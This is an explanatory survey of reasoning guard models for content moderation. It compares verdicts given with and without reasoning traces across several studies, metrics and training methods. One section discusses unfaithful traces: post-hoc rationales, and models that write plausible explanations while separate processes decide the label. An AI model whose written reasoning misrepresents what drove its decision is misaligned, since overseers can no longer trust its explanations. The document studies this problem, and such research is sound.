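# Reasoning before the verdict in content-moderation models trained with reinforcement learning

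## What a reasoning moderation model does

Content moderation means checking posts, messages or images against written rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Social platforms do it to what their users publish. Companies that run chatbots do it to both sides of a conversation, the prompt a person types and the reply that comes back. A moderation model is a language model that does the checking: it takes in the rules and a piece of content and outputs a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Papers also call such models guard models, guardrails or safeguards. The written rules are the policy. (Papers on reinforcement learning use the same word for the model under training, which is a different thing.)

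Since early 2025, many developers have trained moderation models to write out an argument, called the reasoning trace, before giving a label, called the verdict. A model that gives only the label returns a direct verdict. Writing a trace takes time and computing power for every item, so it matters whether traces improve the labels and whether moderators can learn from them why the model flagged a post.

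### One post, two ways of judging it

Suppose a tenant writes on a neighbourhood forum, "If they raise the rent again I'm burning this building down lol." The forum's policy bans threats of violence but exempts obvious exaggeration with no sign of a plan. Reasonable moderators could disagree about whether this post breaks the policy.

The Meta models described in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) receive an instruction, the policy and the content, joined end to end. The prompt can also include the account's name, country, follower count and recent posts. The models output a reasoning trace, a label and a probability that the content violates the policy. Developers fix the layout of the output so that a program can find the verdict. In *RSafe*, for example, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) instruct their model to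 reason step by step between "think" tags and then put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box.

For the rent post, the model might write between the tags that the policy covers threats of violence and that the post mentions arson against a real building. It might then write that the "lol" and the complaint about rent point to exaggeration, and that the post gives no date, method or named victim, so the exemption applies. After the closing tag, it would output the label "safe".

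The probability comes from the way language models write. They produce one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the trace finish, append the opening of an answer field, and compare the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. For a direct verdict, they append the same fragment right after the prompt. The rent post might get a 40% probability of "unsafe" as a direct verdict and 4% after the trace above (both numbers invented). With the usual cut-off of 50%, the post stays up either way, but an operator who flags everything above 30% would flag it only under the direct verdict.

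The direct probability is conditional on the policy and the post, while the other is also conditional on one particular argument, which often already includes a conclusion before the model gives its label. If the same model had happened to write a trace that focused on arson, the figure might have been close to 100%. Chegini and colleagues tracked this effect in a real case by cutting a trace off after each token and reading the label probability at that point. For a harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" went from 9% at the start of the trace to 99% at the end.

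### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model an input and a finished output, then adjusts the model to make each token of that output more probable. When a model is trained to give a verdict directly, the output is little more than the label. A reasoning model's output also includes the reasoning trace before the label, so most of the tokens it is trained to produce belong to the trace. Most moderation datasets contain only content and labels, so developers usually have a larger model write the traces.

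In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying text. It produces several attempts, called rollouts, at the same input, each with its own trace and verdict. A program scores the rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Zheng and colleagues and the Meta team both use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each rollout's score with the average for its group. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the verdict matches the correct label. *RSafe* combines an outcome reward with a check that the output follows the required layout. Neither measures the quality of the argument, so if the correct label for the rent post is "safe", a trace that misreads the exemption and ends in "safe" gets the same score as a careful one.

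### Counting the errors

Most disputes about these models depend on which errors a study counts. In a hypothetical test set of 1,200 posts, 200 violate the policy, and a model gives each post a probability of being unsafe.

| | Flagged, cut-off 50% | Passed, cut-off 50% | Flagged, cut-off 97% | Passed, cut-off 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 violating posts | 160 | 40 | 70 | 130 |
| 1,000 acceptable posts | 50 | 950 | 10 | 990 |

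At the 50% cut-off, the model flags 210 posts, 160 of them correctly, so its precision is 160/210, or 76%. Recall is the share of violating posts that it catches, 160/200, or 80%. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 78% here; it is low if either precision or recall is low. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts wrongly flagged, 50/1,000, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all posts labelled correctly, is 92.5%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a model that flagged nothing would score 83%.

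In the table, the cut-off has to rise to 97% before at most 1% of acceptable posts get flagged. The model still catches 70 of the 200 violating posts at that cut-off, so its recall at 1% false positives is 35%. This figure depends only on how the scores rank the posts (Na, 2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*), so rescaling the probabilities cannot improve it. Two models with the same F1 can differ widely on this measure.

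The strict figure matters because violations are usually rarer in live traffic than in test sets. On a forum where one post in a hundred breaks the rules, this model would correctly flag 800 of every 100,000 posts and wrongly flag 4,950 at the 50% cut-off. At the 97% cut-off, it would correctly flag 350 and wrongly flag 990. Chegini and colleagues argue that deployed classifiers often have to run below a 1% false-positive rate for this sort of reason. Liu and colleagues at Meta fix precision instead, reporting recall at 90% precision. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all cut-offs.

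### From labels to traces

Earlier moderation models gave a verdict without reasoning first. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The prompt contains the policy as a numbered list of categories with descriptions. The first token of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and its probability serves as the score. If the label is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. Operators can edit the list of categories in the prompt without retraining the model. To train the model to follow such edits, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from some training prompts and changed the correct label to "safe".

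Later models had a broader task. WildGuard, from the research institute Ai2, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) kept those three labels but had the model write a reasoning trace before giving them. In the paper, first posted in January 2025, they argued that label-only models explain nothing and handle new kinds of harm poorly.

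Their training corpus, which other researchers have built experiments on, holds 127,544 examples with 460,659 reasoning steps, or about 3.6 steps each. The content and labels come from four existing datasets, and WildGuardTrain alone supplies 68% of the examples. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues gave it the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and asked for small steps consistent with the conclusion. This is a sensible way to get tidy examples, but it is also a reason for caution about what a model learns from them, because GPT-4o was justifying labels it had been given rather than working them out.

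Training has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters to reproduce the traces and labels. The second works on hard cases. The stage-one model answers each training input several times, and an input counts as hard if some answers are right and some wrong. Three more models, each trained on a different part of the corpus, contribute further hard cases. From each one the researchers take a correct output and an incorrect output, traces included, and train the model to prefer the correct one. The method is a weighted form of direct preference optimization (DPO), with this loss for each pair:

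loss = −α log σ(A − B)

A measures how much more probable the correct output has become than it was under a frozen reference model, B measures the same for the incorrect output, and σ maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A increases relative to B. The weight α ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and is larger for inputs that the model got wrong more often. This stage used 14,000 to 23,000 pairs, depending on model size, and raised average F1 by 0.7 to 1.0 points over the first stage.

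GuardReasoner's second stage is preference training on a fixed set of pairs collected before the stage begins, though people sometimes group it with reinforcement learning. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new rollouts as it changes, and the reward is applied to those rollouts. A result about GuardReasoner is therefore evidence about imitation plus preference training, and it may not carry over to a model trained with GRPO.

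Two later studies reuse the corpus to test the effect of the traces. Na trains the same base model on it twice, once with the traces and once with only the labels. Chegini and colleagues fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on it and compare verdicts with and without a trace.

*RSafe* followed in June 2025, using online reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. Large companies have since released their own reasoning models, including Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, both listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark. *AdaGuard* (2026), one of the newest designs, makes the reasoning trace optional and bases the trace's reward on whether it corrects or spoils the verdict the model would have given without it. Reinforcement learning remains less common, however; *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports that most existing reasoning guard models still learn through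 supervised training.

### Three questions about a trace

The trace for the rent post should, among other things, be grounded in the policy, which means applying the rule as written and describing the post correctly. A trace fails if it cites a nonexistent rule against mentioning fire or leaves out the "lol".

A trace can also be checked for whether the verdict follows from it. The argument above ends with the exemption, so "safe" follows and "unsafe" would not. A trace can pass this check and still fail on grounding if it reasons correctly from an invented rule.

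The hardest question is whether the trace produced the verdict. The model might have output "safe" whatever it wrote between the tags, in which case the trace is a post-hoc rationale, a justification for a verdict already settled, even if every sentence in it is true. Reading the trace more carefully can't settle this, so someone has to change the reasons, for instance by inserting an argument that the exemption does not apply, and see whether the label changes. If it does, the trace is causally faithful in at least that case.

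*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions. It calls a moderation model reliable only if its reasoning is grounded in the policy and its decision follows from that reasoning. It also warns that a model may learn to write plausible rationales while partly separate internal processes produce its decision. Doing well on the first two questions therefore doesn't settle the third.

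The term "faithfulness" can be confusing because the literature uses it for all three. Liu and colleagues at Meta use it for how well the output follows the instructions, and pair it with "factuality", meaning agreement with the facts given in the policy. Both fall under grounding. Wang and colleagues use "faithful enforcement" to mean that the verdict carries out the trace's conclusion. In broader research on language models, the word usually refers to whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer.

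Even within that last sense, results depend on the method of measurement. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a model had switched its answer to match a misleading hint, and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to judge the remaining cases raised the share to 82.6%, while a single stricter judge model gave 69.7% on the same traces. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise finds that existing metrics measure different things and should not be substituted for one another. Readers can therefore learn very little from a claim that a moderation model gives "faithful" explanations unless they know what the researchers measured.

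*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that reasoning guardrails generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful. *GuardReasoner* does include a human study, in which three annotators saw the model's label and reasoning trace for items the model had apparently got wrong, then relabelled them. The study shows whether a trace can persuade a reader that the original label was mistaken, which is useful for cleaning up a dataset. Liu and colleagues call it a crude proxy for explainability, and they left the agreement between trace and verdict for future work.

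## Whether reasoning improves accuracy under a fixed policy

When the policy stays the same from training to use, writing a reasoning trace first seems to add little or nothing to the accuracy of models trained by imitation. Two studies trained versions of one model with and without traces, and the versions without them did as well or better. Reinforcement learning may change this. In one large moderation model, explaining first was slightly less accurate than giving a direct verdict before reinforcement learning and slightly more accurate afterward, although the test leaves some doubt about the cause.

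### Why benchmark tables settle little

Papers introducing new moderation models usually include a table of F1 scores in which the new models beat older ones. The models in these tables differ in size, base model and training data as well as in whether they reason. Na makes this criticism of work on reasoning guards as a whole.

The main results of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) show how such a table can mislead. Alibaba calls the model "reasoning-centric", and its eight-billion-parameter version averages 82.8 F1 over ten sets of prompts, against 79.4 for PolyGuard-7B, a conventional classifier. Most of that lead comes from a single test set built to study over-refusal (turning away harmless requests), where XGuard scores 41.9 and PolyGuard 10.3. Without that set, the averages are 87.3 and 87.1. Alibaba also trained the model on 2.8 million examples drawn partly from SEval, which supplies another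 of the ten test sets. The model outputs its label as the first token and gives an explanation afterwards if asked, so its scores do not come from reasoning before the verdict.

An ablation, which removes one ingredient and measures the loss, should give better evidence. *GuardReasoner* reports one in which a one-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces beat a label-trained baseline by 6.30 F1. But Liu and colleagues trained the baseline on a mix of the original datasets and the reasoning model on their new corpus, so the training data differed in more than the traces. Na later trained a label-only model on the new corpus with only the traces removed, and it came within 0.63 F1 of the released GuardReasoner-1B, so most of the 6.30-point gain probably came from something other than the traces.

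Studies of reinforcement learning often compare it with supervised fine-tuning, rather than comparing models with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues at Meta make the first comparison, as does the ablation in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), where models trained with GRPO beat their supervised versions while writing traces of about 177 tokens. These results help someone decide how to train a model that reasons, but they don't show that it should reason.

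### One base model, trained twice

Na's experiment holds nearly everything fixed between two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion parameters. One version is trained to write the reasoning trace and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both train for one pass over the *GuardReasoner* corpus with the same optimizer and schedule. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds and tested it on 13 public datasets covering harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. The main score is the mean F1 score across those three tasks.

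| Base model | Parameters | Trace, then label | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90 |

On Llama the difference is 0.07 points. Scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. With three runs on each side, a real difference of half a point in either direction could therefore go unnoticed, but a gain of several points would be visible.

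A single pass may be too little training for a model that has to learn to write an argument as well as a label. Na also adapted the Llama models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen. The released GuardReasoner-1B is a partial check because it went through the full two-stage recipe. It scores 82.05 on Na's tests, so the full recipe gains at most 0.63 points over one pass on labels. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since a longer schedule also raised Na's label-only encoder from 82.90 to 83.37.

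Na treats T5's seven-point loss only as supporting evidence, although it looks large. During training, the model always continues from a correct trace, but in use it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch may badly hurt a small model's accuracy, so the loss could reflect the quality of T5's writing more than the value of reasoning.

LeanGuard, the model Na released, is based on ModernBERT-large, an encoder that reads the whole input at once and outputs a score for each label instead of generating text. LeanGuard beats both Llama versions with about a third of the parameters. But it also has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so the result can't isolate the effect of traces. Na claims only that such a model is sufficient.

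Na concludes that traces bring no measurable gain on a fixed base "at both 1.24B and 3B", but the experiments support this only at 1.24B. Na did not train a label-only 3B model. The 3B figure, 82.50, is for the released GuardReasoner-3B, and a note to the results table says that Na copied it from the *GuardReasoner* paper. Na compares it with the result for the 395-million-parameter encoder. This shows that a small encoder can match a much larger reasoning model on these tests, but a 3B model might still do worse without its traces than with them. The missing 3B comparison matters because larger models may write more useful traces.

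It is less clear why the traces did not help at 1.24 billion parameters. Na suggests that either moderation does not need them or the benchmarks are too easy to show a benefit. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The encoder reaches 81.43 with a quarter of the training data, and corrupting 30% of the labels in one run lowered the score only from 83.04 to 80.56. If a classifier can do that well with so little data or such noisy labels, there may be little room for reasoning to improve accuracy. Na also finds that sampling a new trace rarely changes the verdict, which fits either explanation. Na expects traces to be more useful for policies with several steps, rules that combine, or facts the model has to look up.

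### Switching off a trace the model learned to write

*Reasoning's Razor*, the Apple study by Chegini and colleagues, seems to contradict Na. It reports that reasoning raises the accuracy of fine-tuned models by up to 11.1 points. The 11.1-point gain is in hallucination detection, where Lynx-8B checks whether an answer agrees with the documents it is supposed to rely on. Lynx scores 83.0% with a reasoning trace and 71.9% without. On safety, the fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter Llama scores 80.6% with a trace and 76.9% without, a gain of 3.6 points when calculated from unrounded scores.

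This is still a gain on the corpus where Na found none. The likely explanation is that the model was never fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning first. The appendix describes a single fine-tuning run of three passes over examples "each augmented with reasoning". Chegini and colleagues got the direct verdicts by making this same model answer without a reasoning trace, rather than by training a second model on labels alone.

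The paper's results for the same Llama model before fine-tuning show what this did to the comparison:

| Llama-3-8B, accuracy on safety | With trace | Without trace |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 80.6% | 76.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the model was more accurate when it gave its verdict without a reasoning trace. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy with a trace by 2.9 points and lowered its accuracy without one by 3.1, so about half of the swing in favour of reasoning comes from the drop in accuracy without a trace. With a trace, the fine-tuned model is only about half a point more accurate than the original model was without one.

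The two studies may therefore not conflict. Na's result is relevant to deciding whether to train on traces, and Apple's to deciding whether to switch off an existing reasoning model's traces to save time. This is probably the main reason the findings differ, but it isn't proven, because the studies differ in other ways too. The Apple model is more than six times as large, and Chegini and colleagues measure accuracy on prompts and responses, while Na's average also includes refusals. Training the eight-billion-parameter model on the same corpus with the traces deleted would do much to settle the question.

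The 50% cut-off also flatters the trace. On the OpenAI Moderation test set, the fine-tuned model is 81.4% accurate with a trace and 66.6% without. But its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violating item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, is 0.921 with the trace and 0.950 without. The direct scores put the items in a better order, and the 50% line was in the wrong place for them. Across all the safety sets AUROC is 0.855 with a trace and 0.884 without, so an operator who can move the cut-off might recover much of the lost accuracy. (At very low false-positive rates the direct verdict is well ahead.)

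The average also combines very different results across test sets. Traces raised scores by 9.7 points on the responses in WildGuardTest but lowered them by 12.5 points on HarmBench and 11.0 on XSTest, a set that includes harmless requests worded like dangerous ones.

Asking models without moderation training to reason first improved their accuracy by varying amounts. Llama-3-1B rose from a very poor 54.5% to 65.8%, while Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 0.3, 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. A reasoning trace may well help a model that has not learned the task, but Na's result suggests that training on labels can provide the same benefit.

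The evidence from hallucination detection is stronger. Fine-tuning improved Lynx-8B by 9.9 points with a trace and 4.7 without, so the 11.1-point gap between the two modes is not explained by fine-tuning having damaged the direct mode. The base model already did better with a trace, 73.1% against 67.2%. The benefit is largest where checking an answer takes several steps. Lynx-8B scores 65.7% with a trace and 51.0% without on DROP, a reading test that requires discrete reasoning over paragraphs, and 69.9% and 53.9% on FinanceBench. This agrees with earlier research that Na cites, which found large gains from step-by-step reasoning almost only in mathematics and symbolic problems. Deciding whether a message is a threat usually takes fewer steps, so the 11.1-point gap is a poor guide to how much moderation would gain.

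### Before and after reinforcement learning

The models that Na and the Apple team fine-tuned on reasoning traces learned to imitate them, whether or not the arguments in them helped the models reach the right label. GRPO favours rollouts that end in the right label, so if some ways of arguing produce that label more often, the model should learn to use them more. Na did not test any models trained with GRPO.

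Alibaba's researchers ran the most direct test of this idea in *YuFeng-XGuard*. They fine-tuned a model on two million examples, then trained a second version further with GRPO, rewarding correct labels. They ran both versions in two modes, label first and explanation first. The table shows F1 on eight groups of tests.

| Test group | Fine-tuned, label first | Fine-tuned, explanation first | After GRPO, label first | After GRPO, explanation first |
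|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 78.54 | 78.39 | 79.75 | 79.84 |
| Responses | 80.63 | 78.34 | 80.58 | 80.89 |
| Multilingual prompts | 76.25 | 74.19 | 76.46 | 79.34 |
| Multilingual responses | 78.51 | 76.42 | 78.21 | 78.55 |
| Attack prompts | 93.66 | 92.47 | 93.79 | 94.09 |
| Attack responses | 83.79 | 82.10 | 83.86 | 83.55 |
| Safe-completion prompts | 89.32 | 88.58 | 89.91 | 90.53 |
| Safe-completion responses | 53.87 | 53.17 | 54.93 | 54.76 |

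After supervised fine-tuning, explaining first scores lower than labelling first in all eight groups, by 1.4 points on average. After GRPO, explaining first scores higher in six groups and averages half a point higher across all eight. GRPO raised the explanation-first scores by 2.2 points on average and the label-first scores by 0.4.

That is a change of direction, but the final advantage is small and uneven. Multilingual prompts account for about 70% of it, and the advantage in the other seven groups averages less than 0.2 points. The paper gives one score per cell and no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. The rise in the explanation-first scores is more convincing because it is at least 1.4 points in every group.

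Translation is a plausible cause of the multilingual gain. Some of Alibaba's training explanations for other languages begin by translating the input, and a model that gives its verdict directly can't write out a translation of the prompt first. But explaining first raised the score on multilingual responses by only 0.34 points, though translation should help there too.

The model's familiarity with one output order could also explain the whole pattern. Alibaba's standard fine-tuning teaches the model to give the label first and then justify it, so explaining first may have scored worse at the start because that order was unfamiliar. This is the reverse of the Apple problem. The GRPO rollouts contained both an explanation and a label, but the paper does not give their order. If the explanation came first, GRPO also gave the model practice in that order, which may account for some of the improvement.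 A model fine-tuned from the start to explain first, or one trained with GRPO to give labels alone, would help separate the two effects. Alibaba reports neither, and takes the result as confirmation that the reward brought the model's reasoning into line with correct outcomes.

Alibaba trained the released model without reinforcement learning because the company wanted a verdict from the first token, with an explanation only on request, and GRPO did little to improve results in that mode. An operator who can wait for an explanation might reasonably choose differently.

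On one of three moderation tasks tested by Liu and colleagues at Meta, a supervised model was right 72% of the time from a single rollout, and at least half of 32 rollouts were right on 77% of items. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 82% and 83%, so the model reached the right verdict more consistently and repeated sampling added little. Liu and colleagues interpret this mainly as better selection among answers the model could already produce, not as a new ability to reason. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning should be limited on items where the supervised model almost never finds the right answer.

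Reinforcement learning on other subjects does not seem to be enough for reasoning to improve moderation accuracy. Chegini and colleagues switched off reasoning in QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, by inserting empty thinking tags. It scored 80.6% on safety with reasoning and 80.4% without. With reasoning, K2-Think gained 0.7 points and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.7. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a reasoning model decides whether to comply with a request or refuse it. Turning thinking on left 70–97% of the decisions unchanged. No model consistently improved at both resisting harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, and most of the change reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

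### The same test on hateful memes

Research on hateful memes has gone further with comparisons on a single base model. A meme combines a picture with a caption, and the insult often depends on how the two fit together, so an explanation might help. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use the same three datasets and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and benign classes.

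| Method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Verdict | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on labels (Mei and colleagues) | Direct | 71.9 | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuned on labels (Xu and colleagues) | Direct | 71.1 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations and labels (Xu and colleagues) | After explanation | 65.2 | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Plain GRPO (Mei and colleagues) | After explanation | 63.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
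| ExPO-HM (Mei and colleagues) | After explanation | 74.7 | 80.7 | 75.6 |
| ProKDA (Xu and colleagues) | Direct | 80.2 | 78.1 | 75.7 |

Xu and colleagues, like Na, trained each version in the mode in which they tested it, and found that explaining first lowered scores by six to eight points. They attribute the drop to interference between learning to explain and learning to classify. Their training explanations may also contribute, because the agent that wrote them could see the correct label, whereas the trained model has to explain a meme without seeing the label.

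Even after training with plain GRPO, which rewards a correct label and the right layout, models that explained first scored lower than directly fine-tuned models on all three datasets. The same was true at seven billion parameters, where the scores were 74.5, 76.8 and 73.2 against 75.0, 78.1 and 75.6 for direct fine-tuning. Mei and colleagues think a yes-or-no reward is too weak to guide the explanation. The responses after this training also averaged only 28 tokens on the hateful-or-benign task, so they may not have contained much reasoning.

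ExPO-HM adds three things: a warm-up on a written list of violation types, a schedule that trains the model to name the attack or target before training it on the simpler yes-or-no task, and a reward for confident correct answers. Adding these in turn raised a seven-billion-parameter model's F1 on Hateful Memes from 74.5 to 75.8, then 78.4, then 81.1. The final model beats direct fine-tuning on every dataset, so reinforcement learning can produce a model that explains first and is more accurate than one fine-tuned to answer directly.

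ExPO-HM's lead over the direct model is harder to attribute to its explanations because ExPO-HM also learns from detailed labels for attack type and target, while the direct model's yes-or-no scores can come from training on yes-or-no labels alone. The main comparisons include no direct-verdict model with the same warm-up, schedule and reinforcement learning. RA-HMD, a direct system that uses the same seven-billion-parameter base and also retrieves similar examples, scores 0.9 to 1.3 points below ExPO-HM.

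Xu and colleagues' ProKDA method trains a model with explanations but has it give its verdict without writing one. The model first learns from written background about each meme, together with its label. It then trains on labels alone, and finally preference training focuses on the memes it was least sure about. At three billion parameters, this direct model scores 5.5 points above ExPO-HM on Hateful Memes, 2.6 below on MAMI and level on PrideMM. The scores come from two different teams, but their direct baselines agree to within a point, so the comparison is probably fair. Written explanations may therefore help in training even when the model does not write one before its verdict.

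## Whether reasoning helps when the policy is new or changes

Most tests so far used policies close to the ones the models had trained on. But operators also add and revise rules, so models must apply wording they have never seen. Reasoning before the verdict helps a lot here if the model hasn't practiced applying rules it is given. Models trained on many different rules do almost as well without reasoning, although it still seems useful when a new rule permits something the model learned to flag.

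### Why an unfamiliar rule is harder

A conventional classifier never receives the policy, as OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It learns what labelled violations have in common and flags posts that resemble them. If the operator changes the rule, the same post may need the opposite label.

Exceptions add to the difficulty. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, use a conversation in which a user with a deadline and a pressing editor asks a chatbot about using a named person's public social-media posts. The chatbot gives guidance and leaves out any disclaimer. Simplified, two of the rules are:

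- **Base rule:** the chatbot must make clear that such guidance is general information and not legal advice.
- **Exception:** if the user is under deadline pressure, the base rule is waived, but the chatbot must tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have cleared it.

A moderation model might start with the base rule and find an apparent violation, because the disclaimer is missing. It then has to check whether the exception applies. The exception does apply, because of the deadline and the editor, so the missing disclaimer is not a violation. But the exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop, and the chatbot never did. The conversation therefore violates the exception's requirement, not the base rule.

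A model that only recognised a privacy problem would also output "unsafe" and be right by luck. If the chatbot had told the user to stop, the same shortcut would have produced a false positive. A model that gives a direct verdict has to work this out before its first token, while one that writes a reasoning trace can write down that the exception applies and use that sentence when it checks the next condition.

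Zhang and colleagues built 3,000 policies, averaging about 21 rules each, for 1,000 conversations, and asked models to list every rule a conversation violated. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, got the whole list right 54.0% of the time when the rules were independent. Adding exceptions and conditions lowered this to 35.3%, and rewriting the policies around invented concepts lowered it to 12.9%. *DynaGuard* (2025), which introduces a moderation model for user-defined policies, finds that Qwen3, Alibaba's general-purpose model, becomes less accurate as policies grow from one rule to more than 40. Both results suggest there is more room for a reasoning trace to help than on the usual benchmarks, though neither isolates its effect.

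### Adding a rule and moving a boundary

Alibaba tested this more directly for *YuFeng-XGuard*. In one test, an online shop adds rules about prohibited goods. In the other, the operator widens or narrows an existing category. Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, so each pair of Qwen3 rows in the table uses the same weights. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Added rules: recall | Precision | F1 | Changed categories: recall | Precision | F1 |
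|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 32 | 99 | 49 | 4 | 50 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 86 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 56 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 72 | 92 | 81 | 95 | 50 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 91 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 64 | 77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64 | 99 | 77 | 95 | 52 | 67 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, label first | 84 | 99 | 91 | 89 | 65 | 75 |

On the added rules, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's F1 from 49 to 92. Nearly all of the gain is in recall, since the model was almost never wrong when it flagged something. A lower cut-off might have caught some of the missed items without thinking, but Alibaba reports results at only one cut-off.

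The even larger rise on changed categories, from 7 to 71, is misleading. Without thinking, both Qwen3 models had a precision of 50%, although one caught 4% of the violating items and the other 95%. This would happen if half of the test set violated the rules and neither model could distinguish the violating items from the rest. On such a set, a model that flagged everything would score 67.

If the set is split that way, accuracy is a better measure than F1. With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rises from about 50% to 60% and Qwen3-32B's from 50% to 71%. The larger model gains more, which the F1 scores don't show. But Qwen3-8B with thinking would still wrongly flag about three-quarters of the acceptable items.

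### Training a model to follow changing rules

XGuard scored 91 and 75 on these tests while giving its label first. Alibaba had trained it on examples in which the correct label depends on the supplied rule. To make each example, a larger model wrote a new rule for an existing item. The rule added, widened or narrowed a category, and was meant either to keep the item's original label or to reverse it. The larger model then labeled the item again under the new rule, and a second model discarded the example if it disagreed with that label. The training data therefore included harmless text that a new rule prohibited and harmful text that a narrower rule allowed.

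This is good evidence that a model can learn to apply new rules without writing a reasoning trace first. But Alibaba also wrote the tests, which use the same kinds of rule change as the training data, so XGuard had an advantage over Qwen3.

One of Alibaba's own examples shows where a direct verdict may go wrong. The widened rule bans describing a non-private body part with more than three adjectives in a suggestive context. The test sentence uses three adjectives for "fingers" and two for the curve of a collarbone, so it is allowed if the limit applies to each body part separately. XGuard flagged it with 90% confidence. Its explanation attributes four adjectives to the collarbone but lists five, three of which describe the fingers. XGuard generated the explanation after the label, so a correct count there could not have changed the label.

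A model can also score well while making little use of the particular rule. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting from the policy only the rule that each violating item broke, so that "safe" became the correct label. Qwen3-4B changed its answer to "safe" in 64% of cases without thinking and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although its F1 under the full policy was 56.6, slightly above the 55.1 of Qwen3-4B with thinking.

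DynaGuard-8B may be flagging content that resembles violations in its training data, whether or not the current policy forbids it. The figure for Qwen3-4B without thinking is harder to interpret because its F1 was only 26.9, so it may have been labelling many of these items "safe" to begin with. An operator who expects to revise a policy can run the same test by deleting a rule and checking whether the labels change to match.

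### NVIDIA's comparison on custom policies

*Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, NVIDIA, 2025) tests two versions of the same base model, one trained with reasoning traces and one without, on unfamiliar policies. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces after seeing the correct labels. One set of custom policies, DynaGuardrail, covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection (text meant to hijack a model's instructions). The other, CoSA, covers settings where the usual safety rules may not apply, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script. The table gives F1 scores.

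| Base model and training | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one-sentence traces | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, labels only | 80.7 | 84.4 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, full traces | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, one-sentence traces | 83.2 | 86.6 | 81.9 |

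The first column is also relevant to fixed policies. Traces raised scores by 0.9 points on Llama and 2.3 on Gemma, whereas the one-billion-parameter comparison described earlier found no gain. The scores average four sampled outputs per item, but that doesn't show how much they would vary if Sreedhar and colleagues retrained the models.

Averaged over the two sets of custom policies, CoSA and DynaGuardrail, reasoning traces raised Llama's score from 84.5 to 87.8 and Gemma's only from 83.1 to 83.4. Almost all of Llama's gain came from CoSA. Its small gain on DynaGuardrail may not exist, because the summary gives the label-only model 87.1, but that model's four published category scores average 88.5, which would put it ahead of the reasoning model.

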